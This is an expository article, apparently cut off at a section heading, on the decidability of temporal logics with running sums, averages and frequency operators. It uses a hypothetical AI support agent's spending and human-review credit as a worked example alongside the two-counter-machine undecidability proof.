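# Temporal logic with sums and averages: what can and cannot be decided

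## Temporal logic, accumulated values and decidability

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. A typical formula expresses a requirement such as "every request eventually gets an answer" or "the lift never moves with its doors open". In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using it to reason about programs, and engineers adopted it largely because a computer can automatically check such a requirement against a finite model of a system.

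Requirements of this kind concern facts that hold or fail at a given moment. Many others concern amounts that build up. For example, a budget limits total spending, a service contract sets a minimum success rate, and a battery must never run flat. Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values*, added assertions about sums and averages to the standard temporal logics and worked out which of the extended logics an algorithm can still check. With running totals, a small logic about branching possibilities remains checkable, but the two best-known temporal logics, LTL and CTL, do not. LTL does remain checkable when the added assertions are about averages over a whole infinite run.

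### A support agent as a finite graph

A *Kripke structure* is a finite graph. Its nodes are the possible states of a system, its arrows (the transitions) are the possible steps, and each state is labelled with the facts true there. In the usual definition, which *Counting CTL* (2012) also uses, every state has at least one outgoing transition, so any finite path can be extended to an infinite one, called a *run*. In the *quantitative* Kripke structures of Boker and colleagues, each state also assigns a rational number to each of finitely many numeric variables.

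One example is an AI agent that handles customer support for a shop. At each step it answers a question, pays a refund, issues a goodwill voucher that the shop's policy forbids, or stops while a person reviews its work. The Boolean variable *ok* is true when the action is within policy. The number *spend* is the money that leaves the shop at that step. The number *credit* tallies human oversight, with +3 for a review and −1 for each unreviewed action. The agent starts in the state *review*.

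| State | ok | spend | credit | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| review (initial) | true | 0 | +3 | answer |
| answer | true | 0 | −1 | answer, refund, voucher, review |
| refund | true | 2 | −1 | answer, review |
| voucher | false | 1 | −1 | voucher, review |

Each state's name also serves as a fact that is true only in that state. The graph lists what the agent can do but contains no probabilities, so it doesn't show how often the agent does it.

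Putting numbers in the states changes little by itself. As Boker and colleagues note, a variable with finitely many values is shorthand for a few Boolean ones, so "spend is at most 2 at every step" is still ordinary temporal logic. Difficulties arise when the numbers are added up along a run.

### Formulas about time

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes single runs. Besides the usual "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬), it has four operators:

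- X, "next": X ok means that the agent's next action is within policy.
- F, "eventually": F review means that a person reviews the agent now or at some later step.
- G, "always": G ok means that the present action and all later ones are within policy.
- U, "until": ok U review means that a review does come, and that every action before it is within policy.

A structure satisfies an LTL formula when every run from its initial state does.

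Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the different runs that can branch from a state. Every temporal operator has a quantifier in front, either E ("on some run from here") or A ("on all runs from here"). EF voucher means that at least one of the agent's possible runs leads to a voucher. AX answer means that the next action is an answer on every run, which is true only in the state *review*.

The two logics differ. The LTL formula GF review requires reviews to keep happening forever, and the agent violates it because the graph allows it to answer questions forever without another review. The CTL formula AG EF review requires only that a review stay possible from every state the agent can reach. The agent satisfies this formula because a review stays possible even on the run where none ever happens again.

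*EF logic*, a small part of CTL that is important for decidability, allows only EX and EF and their duals AX and AG. (AG φ is equivalent to ¬EF¬φ, because φ holds everywhere exactly when no run reaches a place where it fails.) It excludes EG, "some run on which φ holds forever", and EU, "some run on which φ holds until ψ".

### Sums and averages along a run

Write a run as s₁, s₂, s₃, … and let v(sᵢ) be the value of the variable v in the state sᵢ. The running sum and running average after n steps are

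Sumₙ(v) = v(s₁) + v(s₂) + … + v(sₙ)

Avgₙ(v) = Sumₙ(v) / n

In formulas the index disappears, since Sum(v) and Avg(v) always refer to the present moment. A Boolean variable counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, so Avg(ok) is the share of actions so far that were within policy. Here is the credit tally over the first eight steps of one run of the agent:

| Step | State | credit | Sum(credit) | Avg(credit) |
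|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | review | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | answer | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | refund | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | answer | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | voucher | −1 | −1 | −1/5 |
| 6 | review | +3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 7 | answer | −1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 8 | answer | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent is in the state *answer* at steps 2, 4, 7 and 8, with running sums of 2, 0, 1 and 0, so the assertion Sum(credit) ≥ 1 is true at some visits and false at others. The standard algorithm for CTL marks each state of the graph with the formulas true in it, but here a state may have no single correct marking. Boker and colleagues therefore evaluate formulas on the *computation tree*, which unrolls the graph so that every finite history has its own node. The tree is infinite and the totals on it can grow without limit, so no finite set of markings would be enough there either.

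Assertions about Sum and Avg are *prefix-accumulation* assertions, since they cover the run from its start to the present moment. They may compare variables with each other, as in Sum(credit) ≥ 2·Sum(spend) + 5, but a single assertion may not mix sums with averages. For questions of decidability, averages can be replaced by sums. For example, Avg(ok) ≥ 1/2 can be expressed by adding a variable that equals +1/2 in every state where ok is true and −1/2 in every other state, and requiring its running sum to be at least 0. The same method works for any constant c if the new variable equals the original minus c in every state.

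Requirements on the whole infinite run need something else, because a sum over infinitely many steps usually has no finite value. The standard choice is the *limit average*, also known as the mean payoff, which comes in a lower and an upper version:

LimInfAvg(v) = lim (n→∞) inf { Avgₘ(v) : m ≥ n }

LimSupAvg(v) = lim (n→∞) sup { Avgₘ(v) : m ≥ n }

Here inf is the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers and sup is the least upper bound. The running averages eventually stay above any given number less than LimInfAvg(v) and below any given number greater than LimSupAvg(v). If the averages converge, both values equal their limit. On a run with ever longer stretches of good and bad behaviour, the averages may not converge, and then the two values differ.

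If the agent repeats the cycle review, answer, answer, answer forever, its credit returns to 0 every four steps and never exceeds 3, so both limit averages are 0. If it instead repeats the first five steps of the table, each repetition lowers its credit by 1. Both limit averages are then −1/5, and the running sum eventually falls below every bound.

A finite beginning has no effect on a limit average. An agent might give one answer after its initial review, hand out a thousand vouchers, go through a second review and then answer properly forever. Its LimInfAvg(ok) is 1, although only 2 of its 1,002 actions before the second review were good. Requiring the average to be at least 0.95 at all times is therefore very different from requiring the long-run average to be at least 0.95.

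Boker and colleagues write EFΣ and CTLΣ for EF logic and CTL extended with assertions on running sums and averages, and LTLlim for LTL extended with assertions that compare limit averages with constants.

### Why no finite automaton can keep the tally

A finite automaton has finitely many states. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time, changes state at each symbol, and accepts or rejects the sequence. The sets of sequences that finite automata recognise are called *regular*, or *ω-regular* when the sequences are infinite. Every plain LTL formula translates into a finite automaton on infinite sequences, and the usual checking algorithms depend on that translation. Plain LTL therefore cannot express any property that finite automata cannot recognise.

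"Avg(ok) is always at least 1/2" is such a property. Here 1 stands for an action within policy and 0 for any other action. Suppose an automaton with k states recognised exactly the sequences that have the property. If it is run separately on blocks of 1s of lengths 1 to k + 1, two different lengths, say i < j, must leave it in the same state, because there are more lengths than states. Both sequences then continue with j zeros, followed by 1s forever.

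The sequence that began with j ones falls to an average of exactly 1/2 and recovers, so it has the property. The one that began with i ones falls to i/(i + j), which is less than 1/2, so it lacks the property. The automaton was in the same state in both cases when the common continuation began, so it must accept both sequences or reject both, and therefore misclassifies one of them.

If an automaton can choose among several moves at each symbol, the argument still works once we replace the current state with the set of states the automaton could be in. There are at most 2ᵏ such sets, so 2ᵏ + 1 lengths are enough.

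The automaton would have to store the surplus of good actions over bad ones, which is unbounded. The example is realistic, since the support agent can give any number of answers and then hand out any number of vouchers. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020), in *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, make the same point with an operator meaning "at least half of the past positions satisfy φ". They use it to define the language of balanced brackets, a textbook example of a non-regular language, with requests as opening brackets and grants as closing ones.

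An upper bound on the sum would remove the difficulty. Twelve states are enough to check "Sum(credit) always stays between 0 and 10", one for each permitted total and one for failure.

### Four questions about one specification

Whether an algorithm can handle a specification depends on what we want to know about it, and at least four different problems have similar names.

*Satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether some run satisfies a formula, without reference to any particular system. A specification writer can use it to check whether a list of requirements contradicts itself. For plain LTL the problem is decidable, and *Modal Fragments* (2026) gives its complexity as PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the formula's length, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. The complexity drops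 to NP-complete when the only temporal operators are F and G, or when X is the only one.

*Model checking* means deciding whether a given structure satisfies a given formula, for example whether a particular agent meets a particular requirement. Definitions vary slightly: Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn look for one run of the structure that satisfies the formula, whereas engineers usually want to know whether all runs do. The difference doesn't matter in a logic with negation, because all runs satisfy φ exactly when no run satisfies ¬φ.

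*Synthesis* is the problem of determining whether some controller meets the specification however its environment behaves, and building one if so. For example, customers might decide what they ask for, while the controller decides when to call in a reviewer. *Quantitative Languages Defined by Functional Automata* (Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin, 2011) treats a version that goes back to the logician Alonzo Church. The system and its environment take turns choosing letters, and the system must ensure that the resulting word is acceptable and has a high enough value.

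*Inclusion* compares two *weighted automata*, which have numbers on their transitions and give each word a value instead of a yes or no. For example, automaton A might assign to each sequence of customer requests the highest cost the agent could incur on it, and automaton B might assign the budget for that sequence. Inclusion holds if B accepts every word that A accepts and A's value for that word is never above B's, so one comparison covers infinitely many request sequences.

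The same kind of specification can be decidable for one of these problems and undecidable for another. For example, model checking is decidable for Boolean combinations of limit-average conditions, such as "either LimInfAvg(ok) ≥ 0.95 and LimInfAvg(credit) ≥ 0, or LimInfAvg(spend) ≤ 0.1". But Velner (2014), in *Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games are Undecidable*, proved that when a second player controls part of the graph, no algorithm can determine in general whether the first player can enforce such a condition.

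For weighted automata, too, decidability depends on the problem, so a quantitative specification language can be called "decidable" only with respect to a particular problem. Filiot and colleagues study *functional* automata, in which all accepting runs on the same word have the same value. For sums and averages, inclusion between functional automata is decidable, but Church's synthesis problem is decidable only if the automata are also deterministic, meaning that they never have more than one possible move. Without the functional restriction, even inclusion between sum automata is undecidable, although an algorithm can still determine whether some word reaches a given value.

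### Two-counter machines and undecidability

A decision problem is an infinite set of yes-or-no questions, called instances. It is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

Alan Turing proved by contradiction in the 1930s that no program can always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. Suppose a program H could. Then we could build a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when run on its own text. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D runs on its own text, it halts exactly if it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

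For proofs about temporal logic it helps to have the simplest kind of program for which halting is still undecidable. A *two-counter machine* has two counters, x and y, each holding a natural number of any size. Its program is a finite list of commands that add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, test it for zero, jump to another line, or halt. This is an example from Boker and colleagues:

1. if x = 0 go to line 5, otherwise go to line 2
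2. x := x − 1
3. y := y + 1
4. go to line 1
5. halt

The program adds x to y and sets x to 0. Started with x = 2 and y = 1, it runs lines 1 to 4 twice, finds that x is 0, and halts after ten commands with x = 0 and y = 3.

Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of 0s and 1s. Cutting the tape at the reading head gives two stacks of digits, each of which can be treated as a binary number. Adding a digit to a stack doubles the number (and perhaps adds 1), and removing a digit halves it. A counter machine can do both with a spare counter as scratch space, so four counters can simulate two stacks. Two counters can then simulate those four. One holds the four counts a, b, c and d as the single number 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ·7ᵈ, and the other is scratch space. Adding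 1 to a doubles this number, and c is zero exactly when 5 does not divide it. The simulation is very slow, but speed doesn't affect whether a program halts. An algorithm that decided halting for two-counter machines would therefore decide it for all programs, and no such algorithm exists.

One can prove that model checking is undecidable by mechanically translating each two-counter machine into a structure and a formula, such that the structure satisfies the formula exactly when the machine runs forever. A model-checking algorithm for such formulas would then solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, which is impossible. Boker and colleagues give such a translation for logics with EG or EU, using the running sums of two numeric variables as the counters.

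An undecidability theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every instance, but individual instances may still be trivial. The program above clearly halts from every starting point, and with "x := x + 1" in line 2 it clearly runs forever unless x starts at zero. Likewise, model checking for LTL with running sums is undecidable, yet it is easy to see that the support agent violates G(Sum(credit) ≥ 0), because it can give four answers in a row after its initial review, which brings the total to −1 at step 5.

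Even large and difficult collections of instances can sometimes be decided. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, determined whether each of 181,385,789 five-state Turing machines halts when started on a blank tape, and checked the whole proof with the Coq proof assistant. The longest run of a five-state machine that halts is 47,176,870 steps.

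Methods that sometimes give up are also still possible. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that take a Turing machine and return "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown", each built to recognise one pattern of endless behaviour. Such a method is *sound* if its definite answers are always right and *incomplete* if it sometimes returns "unknown". Undecidability means that every sound method for the whole family is incomplete or fails to finish on some instances. Undecidability does not determine how often this happens on the specifications people actually write, so that has to be measured.

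### Presburger arithmetic

Decidability results for running sums rely on a decidable theory called *Presburger arithmetic*. Its statements concern the natural numbers and may use addition, equality, the logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". For example, one statement is "Every number is either y + y or y + y + 1 for some y". Statements may also use inequalities and multiplication by a fixed number as abbreviations (3x is x + x + x), but not the product of two variables. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that an algorithm can determine whether any given statement of this kind is true.

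An accumulated sum depends only on how often each state occurs. If the support agent has gone through r reviews and u unreviewed actions, its credit is 3r − u, whatever the order; in the eight-step run above, r = 2 and u = 6 give 0. "The agent can reach a total of at least 3" then means that there are natural numbers r and u with 3r ≥ u + 3 that also meet certain conditions, again expressible by addition alone, ensuring that the counts belong to a connected path through the graph. This method would not work for a requirement that forced the multiplication of two such counts, because the theory of the natural numbers with both addition and multiplication is undecidable.

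## Running sums inside LTL and CTL: why model checking becomes undecidable

In 2011, Boker and colleagues proved that adding the assertion Sum(v) ≥ c makes model checking undecidable for every standard temporal logic that contains EG or EU. CTL contains both operators. LTL has no path quantifiers, but an LTL formula can express the negation of an EG formula, which is enough for the proof. In the 2014 journal version, they list several other logics that the same proof covers, including CTL*, which combines LTL and CTL, and a logic whose only temporal operator is EG.

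The proof is the translation of two-counter machines that the previous section outlined.

### From a program to a graph

A quantitative Kripke structure can encode most of a two-counter machine. Its states represent the lines of the program, and the running sums of two variables, u and v, represent the counters x and y. The variable u is +1 in a state whose line adds 1 to x, −1 in a state whose line subtracts 1 from x, and 0 everywhere else. Sum(u) is then the number of additions to x minus the number of subtractions, which equals the value of x if the counter started at zero. The variable v tracks y in the same way. A few extra commands at the beginning of the program can set other starting values.

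A Kripke structure has no way to test a counter. When a machine reaches "if x = 0 go to line 5, otherwise go to line 2", the value of x determines where it goes, but in a Kripke structure every transition out of a state is always available, whatever the totals are. Boker and colleagues therefore put both branches into the graph and label each with the condition the counter should satisfy there.

Each line that tests x gets two extra states. One is marked *xzero* and leads to the line the program goes to if x is 0, and the other is marked *xpos* and leads to the line it goes to if x is positive. Tests of y use the marks *yzero* and *ypos* in the same way. The state for the halt command is marked *halt* and has an arrow to itself, since every state needs a successor. A program with n lines, t of which are tests, yields n + 2t states.

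The five-line program from the previous section adds x to y and sets x to 0. To start it with x = 1 and y = 0, we put one extra command in front. The result is this structure:

| State | Command | u | v | Mark | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | x := x + 1 | +1 | 0 | none | L1 |
| L1 | test whether x = 0 | 0 | 0 | none | Z, P |
| Z | branch for x = 0 | 0 | 0 | xzero | L5 |
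| P | branch for x > 0 | 0 | 0 | xpos | L2 |
| L2 | x := x − 1 | −1 | 0 | none | L3 |
| L3 | y := y + 1 | 0 | +1 | none | L4 |
| L4 | go to line 1 | 0 | 0 | none | L1 |
| L5 | halt | 0 | 0 | halt | L5 |

The construction assumes that a program never subtracts 1 from a counter that is zero. This assumption loses no generality, because a programmer can always add a test for zero before the subtraction.

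### The formula that rules out wrong branches

A run through this graph may take either branch each time it leaves L1, so most runs don't correspond to anything the program does. The formula has to pick out the one run that does. Boker and colleagues use this condition, in which → means "if … then":

Proper = (xzero → Sum(u) = 0) ∧ (xpos → Sum(u) ≠ 0) ∧ (yzero → Sum(v) = 0) ∧ (ypos → Sum(v) ≠ 0)

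In a state without any of the four marks, Proper is automatically true. It can only fail immediately after a test, when the run has taken a branch that doesn't match the total. The whole specification is then

EG(Proper ∧ ¬halt)

In words, there is a run on which every branch matches the totals and the halt command never comes.

The structure satisfies this formula exactly when the program runs forever. The program is deterministic, so exactly one run takes the right branch at every test. On this correct run, the totals always equal the counters, and Proper holds at every step. On any other run, the totals still equal the counters at the first wrong branch, so the mark on that branch contradicts the total and Proper is false. So only the correct run can satisfy G(Proper ∧ ¬halt), and it does so exactly when it never reaches *halt*.

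An algorithm for model checking would therefore decide whether any given two-counter machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

Here are the correct run of the example and a faulty one. They are the same for the first seven steps.

| Step | Correct run | Sum(u) | Sum(v) | Faulty run | Sum(u) | Sum(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | 0 | start | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | L1 | 1 | 0 | L1 | 1 | 0 |
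| 3 | P | 1 | 0 | P | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | L2 | 0 | 0 | L2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | L3 | 0 | 1 | L3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | L4 | 0 | 1 | L4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | L1 | 0 | 1 | L1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Z | 0 | 1 | P (Proper fails) | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | L5 (halt) | 0 | 1 | L2 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | L5 (halt) | 0 | 1 | L3 | −1 | 2 |

At step 3 the correct run is in P with Sum(u) = 1, and at step 8 it is in Z with Sum(u) = 0, so both branches match. It reaches the halt command at step 9 with the right result, x = 0 and y = 1, but this violates ¬halt. The faulty run avoids halting by entering P a second time, when Sum(u) is already 0. It can then loop forever, but it violates Proper at step 8. Every other run also takes a wrong branch somewhere, so no run satisfies G(Proper ∧ ¬halt). The formula is therefore false, as it should be for a program that halts.

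If line 2 added 1 to x instead, the counter would be positive at every test in the correct run, the run would loop forever, and the formula would be true.

For EU, the formula is E(Proper U halt), which requires a run that reaches the halt command with Proper true at every step before it. The structure satisfies this formula exactly when the program halts. Without Proper, the formula would allow a different kind of faulty run, one that goes straight from L1 at step 2 to Z and halts at step 4, although x is still 1.

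For LTL, the formula is F(¬Proper ∨ halt). Every faulty run satisfies it at its first wrong branch, and the correct run satisfies it only if it halts, so all runs satisfy it exactly when the program halts. The formula's only temporal operator is one F, so limiting how deeply operators are nested would not restore decidability.

### Averages and Boolean facts instead of sums

The condition Proper contains equations, but the theorem allows only assertions of the form Sum(v) ≥ c. Because all totals in the construction are whole numbers, Sum(u) = 0 is equivalent to Sum(u) ≥ 0 ∧ ¬(Sum(u) ≥ 1), and the formula needs no other kind of comparison.

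Averages don't help. A running average is 0 exactly when the running sum is 0, so we can write Avg(u) = 0 and Avg(v) = 0 in Proper and leave the rest of the proof as it is. For other constants, Boker and colleagues use the replacement from the previous section, in which Sum(v′) ≥ 0 stands for Avg(v) ≥ c and v′ equals v − c in every state. The replacement is exact, because after n steps

Avgₙ(v) ≥ c exactly when v(s₁) + … + v(sₙ) ≥ c·n, which holds exactly when (v(s₁) − c) + … + (v(sₙ) − c) ≥ 0.

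For the support agent, Avg(ok) ≥ 0.95 holds exactly when a running sum is at least 0, where each action within policy adds 0.05 and each action outside it subtracts 0.95. One bad action therefore cancels 19 good ones. Similarly, Avg(v) ≥ Avg(w) is equivalent to Sum(v) ≥ Sum(w), since both averages divide by the same number of steps, and a variable equal to v − w turns this into a comparison with 0.

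In the other direction, Sum(v) ≥ c becomes an assertion about averages if the run starts with an extra −c in the sum. The new sum is at least 0 exactly when the old one is at least c, and a sum is at least 0 exactly when its average is. Sums and averages are therefore interchangeable with respect to what an algorithm can check, as long as one may add variables. Boker and colleagues point out that the equivalence does not hold if a specification may use only one variable.

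One might still hope that the problem comes from numbers in the states, and that a system with only true and false facts would be safe. It isn't, because an average can also count how often a fact has been true. The proof replaces u by a Boolean fact p, and each state by two consecutive states that encode the old value:

| Value of u | p in the first state | p in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | false | false |
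| 0 | true | false |
| +1 | true | true |

A second fact, q, encodes v in the same way. After k of the original steps the new run has taken 2k steps, and p has been true k + Sum(u) times. Hence

Avg(p) = (k + Sum(u)) / 2k = 1/2 + Sum(u)/2k

and Avg(p) = 1/2 exactly when Sum(u) = 0. The marks go on the second state of each pair, where the encoding of the current value is complete. In the example, the correct run reaches P after three pairs with p true in 4 of 6 states, an average of 2/3, which rightly differs from 1/2. It reaches Z after eight pairs with p true in 8 of 16 states.

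The adapted condition replaces Sum(u) = 0 with Avg(p) = 1/2 and Sum(v) = 0 with Avg(q) = 1/2. Model checking can therefore be undecidable even for formulas that only measure the share of steps on which a fact has held, and the same may be true for logics with operators for frequency or majority.

### Which ingredients the proof needs

The proof combines two unbounded totals, exact tests of those totals, and a condition that applies at every moment of a single run. Removing these one at a time gives a better idea of how much a specification language must be restricted.

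The undecidability proof requires two unbounded totals. If each total has a known bound, the structure can store it in its states, and ordinary model checking is enough. If only one total is unbounded, the proof fails because halting is decidable for machines with a single counter, so a translation from such machines does not establish undecidability. Another proof might still show that model checking with one variable is undecidable, and Boker and colleagues left the question open.

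*Quantitative verification of weighted Kripke structures* (Bouyer, Gardy and Markey, 2014) studies structures with one weight, which may be positive or negative. For its logics, model checking is decidable when formulas constrain only the accumulated weight, but undecidable when they constrain averages, even if they constrain nothing else. This is consistent with the earlier proof that sums and averages are interchangeable, because that proof relied on adding variables. Suppose a formula compares the average of a single weight w with both 1/3 and 1/2. By the conversion above, the first comparison concerns the sum of w − 1/3 and the second the sum of w − 1/2. After n steps these sums differ by n/6, so averages introduce the number of steps as a second unbounded quantity, even with only one weight. The number of variables in a specification is therefore a poor guide to whether model checking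 is decidable.

The assertion Sum(u) ≥ 0 sets a lower bound on the total and negation supplies an upper bound, so a formula can combine the two to test whether the total is exactly zero. If we drop such exact tests and ask only whether some infinite run keeps both Sum(u) and Sum(v) at 0 or above forever, an algorithm can decide the question. This is called an *energy* problem because the totals behave like battery levels that must never drop below zero.

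The reason is that a higher total can never break the condition. An infinite run has only finitely many states to visit, and its totals are natural numbers (after multiplication by a common denominator, if the values are fractions). By Dickson's lemma, the run must eventually return to an earlier state with neither total lower than before. It could then repeat the stretch in between forever, since each repetition starts with both totals at least as high as in the one before. An algorithm can therefore explore all finite runs that meet the condition, in order of length. Either it finds such a stretch and answers yes, or every branch eventually breaks the condition and it answers no. Boker and colleagues note that more efficient methods solve common energy problems in polynomial time.

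This argument fails once zero tests are allowed, because a larger sum is no longer always at least as good. A stretch that passes the test Sum(u) = 0 on the first round may return to the same state with Sum(u) = 2, and then the test fails on the second round.

Forbidding negation in front of assertions about sums would not be enough to make model checking decidable, because a structure may contain a variable equal to −u, and a lower bound on its sum is an upper bound on Sum(u). If such a bound applies at every step, together with the lower bound on Sum(u), the total stays within a fixed range and the problem becomes finite. Proper is so powerful because its upper bounds apply only in states with the right mark, and the totals can grow freely everywhere else. *Model checking and synthesis for branching* also shows that decidability can depend on the form of the bounds. Its version of CTL for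 structures with several weights is undecidable on a finite structure with three weights, but a subset with restricted bounds is decidable.

The proof needs a condition that holds at every moment of a single run, which EF and AG cannot express. EF checks the totals at one moment of a run, which can be too late to detect an earlier wrong branch. A run might take the branch for x = 0 when x is 1, subtract 1 later, and finish with the same total as a correct run. AG checks every moment, but it does so for all runs at once. AG Proper is therefore false for any program that reaches a test, whether or not the program halts, because one of the two branches is always wrong. Boker and colleagues show that EFΣ, the logic limited to EF, AG, EX and AX, is decidable.

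This also explains why many LTL requirements with running sums can still be checked. "Sum(credit) is always at least 0" is written in an undecidable logic, but a structure satisfies it when *all* runs keep the condition, and the decidable logic EFΣ can express that as AG(Sum(credit) ≥ 0). It is difficult to decide whether *some* run can keep a condition forever, or equivalently whether all runs must eventually break it.

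How often the condition must hold also matters. In the faulty run above, Proper fails at step 8 and never again. Sum(u) is −1 at the next visit to P and −2 at the one after that, and since neither number is 0, both visits match the mark. The run also never halts. The formula EFG(Proper ∧ ¬halt), "on some run, Proper ∧ ¬halt holds forever from some point on", is therefore true of this structure even though the program halts. The translation fails because EFG can hold despite the mistake at step 8. In 2014, Boker and colleagues left open whether EFG, or the related EGF ("on some run, again and again"), could be added to the decidable logic without making it undecidable, which is why they call EF logic maximal only "in a sense".

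Removing G and U from the language doesn't guarantee decidability if another construct can replace them. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Weight Monitoring with Linear Temporal Logic*, study assertions about the weight that a run accumulates over a stretch, where a finite automaton determines which stretches count. They prove model checking undecidable even for formulas that combine such assertions using only "and", "or" and "not", and even when the automata only recognise that a stretch ends in a state of a certain kind. For example, the assertion "every stretch from the start to a state marked xzero has total weight 0" imposes the first clause of Proper at every moment without using a temporal operator.

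Baier and colleagues call their result surprising because Boolean combinations of EF formulas with running sums are decidable. The two halves of EF φ ∧ EF ψ may be true on different runs, whereas two assertions about stretches concern the same run, so together they can force it to pass one test after another.

A Petri net is a model of concurrent processes in which each step consumes and produces tokens, and a step cannot happen if the tokens it needs are missing. Boker and colleagues modelled their proof on Javier Esparza's earlier proof for Petri nets. For Petri nets, however, model checking is undecidable for all the relevant temporal logics, including EF logic. The Petri net itself imposes the token condition at every step. In a quantitative Kripke structure, the totals never block a step, so only the formula can impose such a condition, and a formula restricted to EF and EX cannot do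 so.

### The objection that real specifications do not encode programs

People who write specifications for a living may doubt that this undecidability result matters to them. The proof relies on simulating a two-counter machine, which nobody requires a customer-support agent to do, so they may question why such an artificial construction should determine which logic a practical tool offers.

The usual reply is that a general model checker has to accept every structure and formula of its logic, including artificial ones, whatever its users intend to check. If it always answered correctly, it would do so for the structures in the proof, and would therefore solve the halting problem.

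The construction puts the whole program in the structure. The formula EG(Proper ∧ ¬halt) is short and the same for every two-counter machine, so a tool cannot avoid undecidability by accepting only short formulas or by refusing formulas that look like programs. The formula is also not especially strange. Suppose that the support agent keeps two ledgers, one for refunds promised minus refunds paid and one for goods returned minus goods restocked. Company rules allow it to close a ledger only when the balance is exactly zero, and to send a reminder only when it is not. A manager who asks whether the agent could go on working forever without breaking a rule is asking whether EG(Proper ∧ ¬halt) holds, with other names for the marks.

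An algorithm may still be able to answer the manager's question about this particular agent. For example, if no cycle in the agent's graph passes through a marked state, each run meets only a limited number of exact tests. Those tests can then be combined into a single statement of Presburger arithmetic about how often the run uses each arrow, and an algorithm can decide whether that statement is true.

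Even for the structures in the proof, a checker can always confirm that the formula is false when it is. It follows all runs step by step and abandons each one as soon as Proper fails or *halt* becomes true. If the formula is false, every run is eventually abandoned, and since each state has only finitely many successors, the search finishes after finitely many steps. If the formula is true, the search goes on forever, and no general method can recognise that it will. For E(Proper U halt) the situation is reversed, because a search eventually finds a suitable run if there is one.

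Finally, the reply applies only to tools meant to handle all of CTL or LTL with running sums. If a designer gives up one of the ingredients, the proof no longer applies. The manager's rules need exact balances at marked moments of a single run, but a rule that the agent's credit must never fall below zero, whatever the agent does, needs neither exact balances nor the choice of a run.

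## Majority, frequency and averaging operators

The proof with Avg(p) = 1/2 in the previous section used only true and false facts, so a logic can become undecidable even when the system contains no numbers. Designers of specification languages often use an operator meaning "most of the time" or "in 95 per cent of cases" instead of explicit sums and averages. Several operators have names like "frequency" or "average", but some apply to the future of the run and others to its past, and some return a number instead of true or false. Whether the resulting logic is decidable depends on these details.

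### Six operators on one run

*Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic* (Bollig, Decker and Leucker, 2012) introduced *frequency-until*, a relaxed version of the until operator U, for requirements such as meeting deadlines in at least 95 per cent of cases. The formula φ U^c ψ is true if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds on at least a fraction c of the steps before that. With c = 1 it is the ordinary U.

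*Averaging in LTL* (Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel, 2014) gives formulas values between 0 and 1 instead of using a fixed threshold. Its *averaging until* operator, written φ Uavg ψ here, takes the share of earlier steps at which φ holds, for each step at which ψ holds. The formula's value is the least upper bound of these shares. If φ and ψ themselves have values between 0 and 1, the operator averages the values of φ and caps each average at the value of ψ. The logic also has an operator for the long-run average of a formula's value.

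The operators *past-majority* (PM) and *most frequent letter* (MFL) depend on the earlier steps of a run. In Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn's notation, PM φ means that φ held on at least half of the steps before the current one, and MFL *a* means that no other label has occurred more often than *a* before the current step.

*Counting constraints* add a numerical condition to U. In the logic of *Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2010), the formula F[#voucher ≤ 1] review means that a review comes after at most one voucher, counting from the present step.

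The *truth-value average* φ ⊕ ψ is half the sum of the values of φ and ψ, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. It averages two formulas at one moment rather than over time. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) combines it with other operators.

Suppose that the support agent repeats the cycle review, answer, answer, voucher forever:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
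|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | review | answer | answer | voucher | review | answer | answer | voucher | review |
| ok | true | true | true | false | true | true | true | false | true |

At step 6 the operators give these results. For MFL, the only labels are the names of the states.

| Formula at step 6 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ok U^0.7 review | true | 5 of the 7 steps before the review at step 13 are within policy |
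| ok Uavg review | 3/4 | the shares before successive reviews are 2/3, 5/7, 8/11 and so on |
| PM answer | false | 2 of the 5 earlier steps were answers |
| MFL answer | true | 2 answers, 2 reviews and 1 voucher so far |
| F[#voucher ≤ 1] review | true | one voucher comes before the review at step 9 |
| ok ⊕ G ok | 1/2 | ok is true now, but G ok is false |

Frequency-until can be satisfied at any later review, not only the next one. Only 2 of the 3 steps before the next review, at step 9, are within policy, which is less than 0.7, but the share before the review at step 13 meets the threshold. The shares for later reviews approach 3/4 without reaching it, so ok U^0.75 review is false, although the averaging until has the value 3/4.

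The name "frequency LTL" also has two meanings. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (2015) uses it for a logic whose extra operator, G^p, means that a formula holds along the run with frequency at least p. This operator has no endpoint corresponding to the review in the example.

### Half of the past is enough

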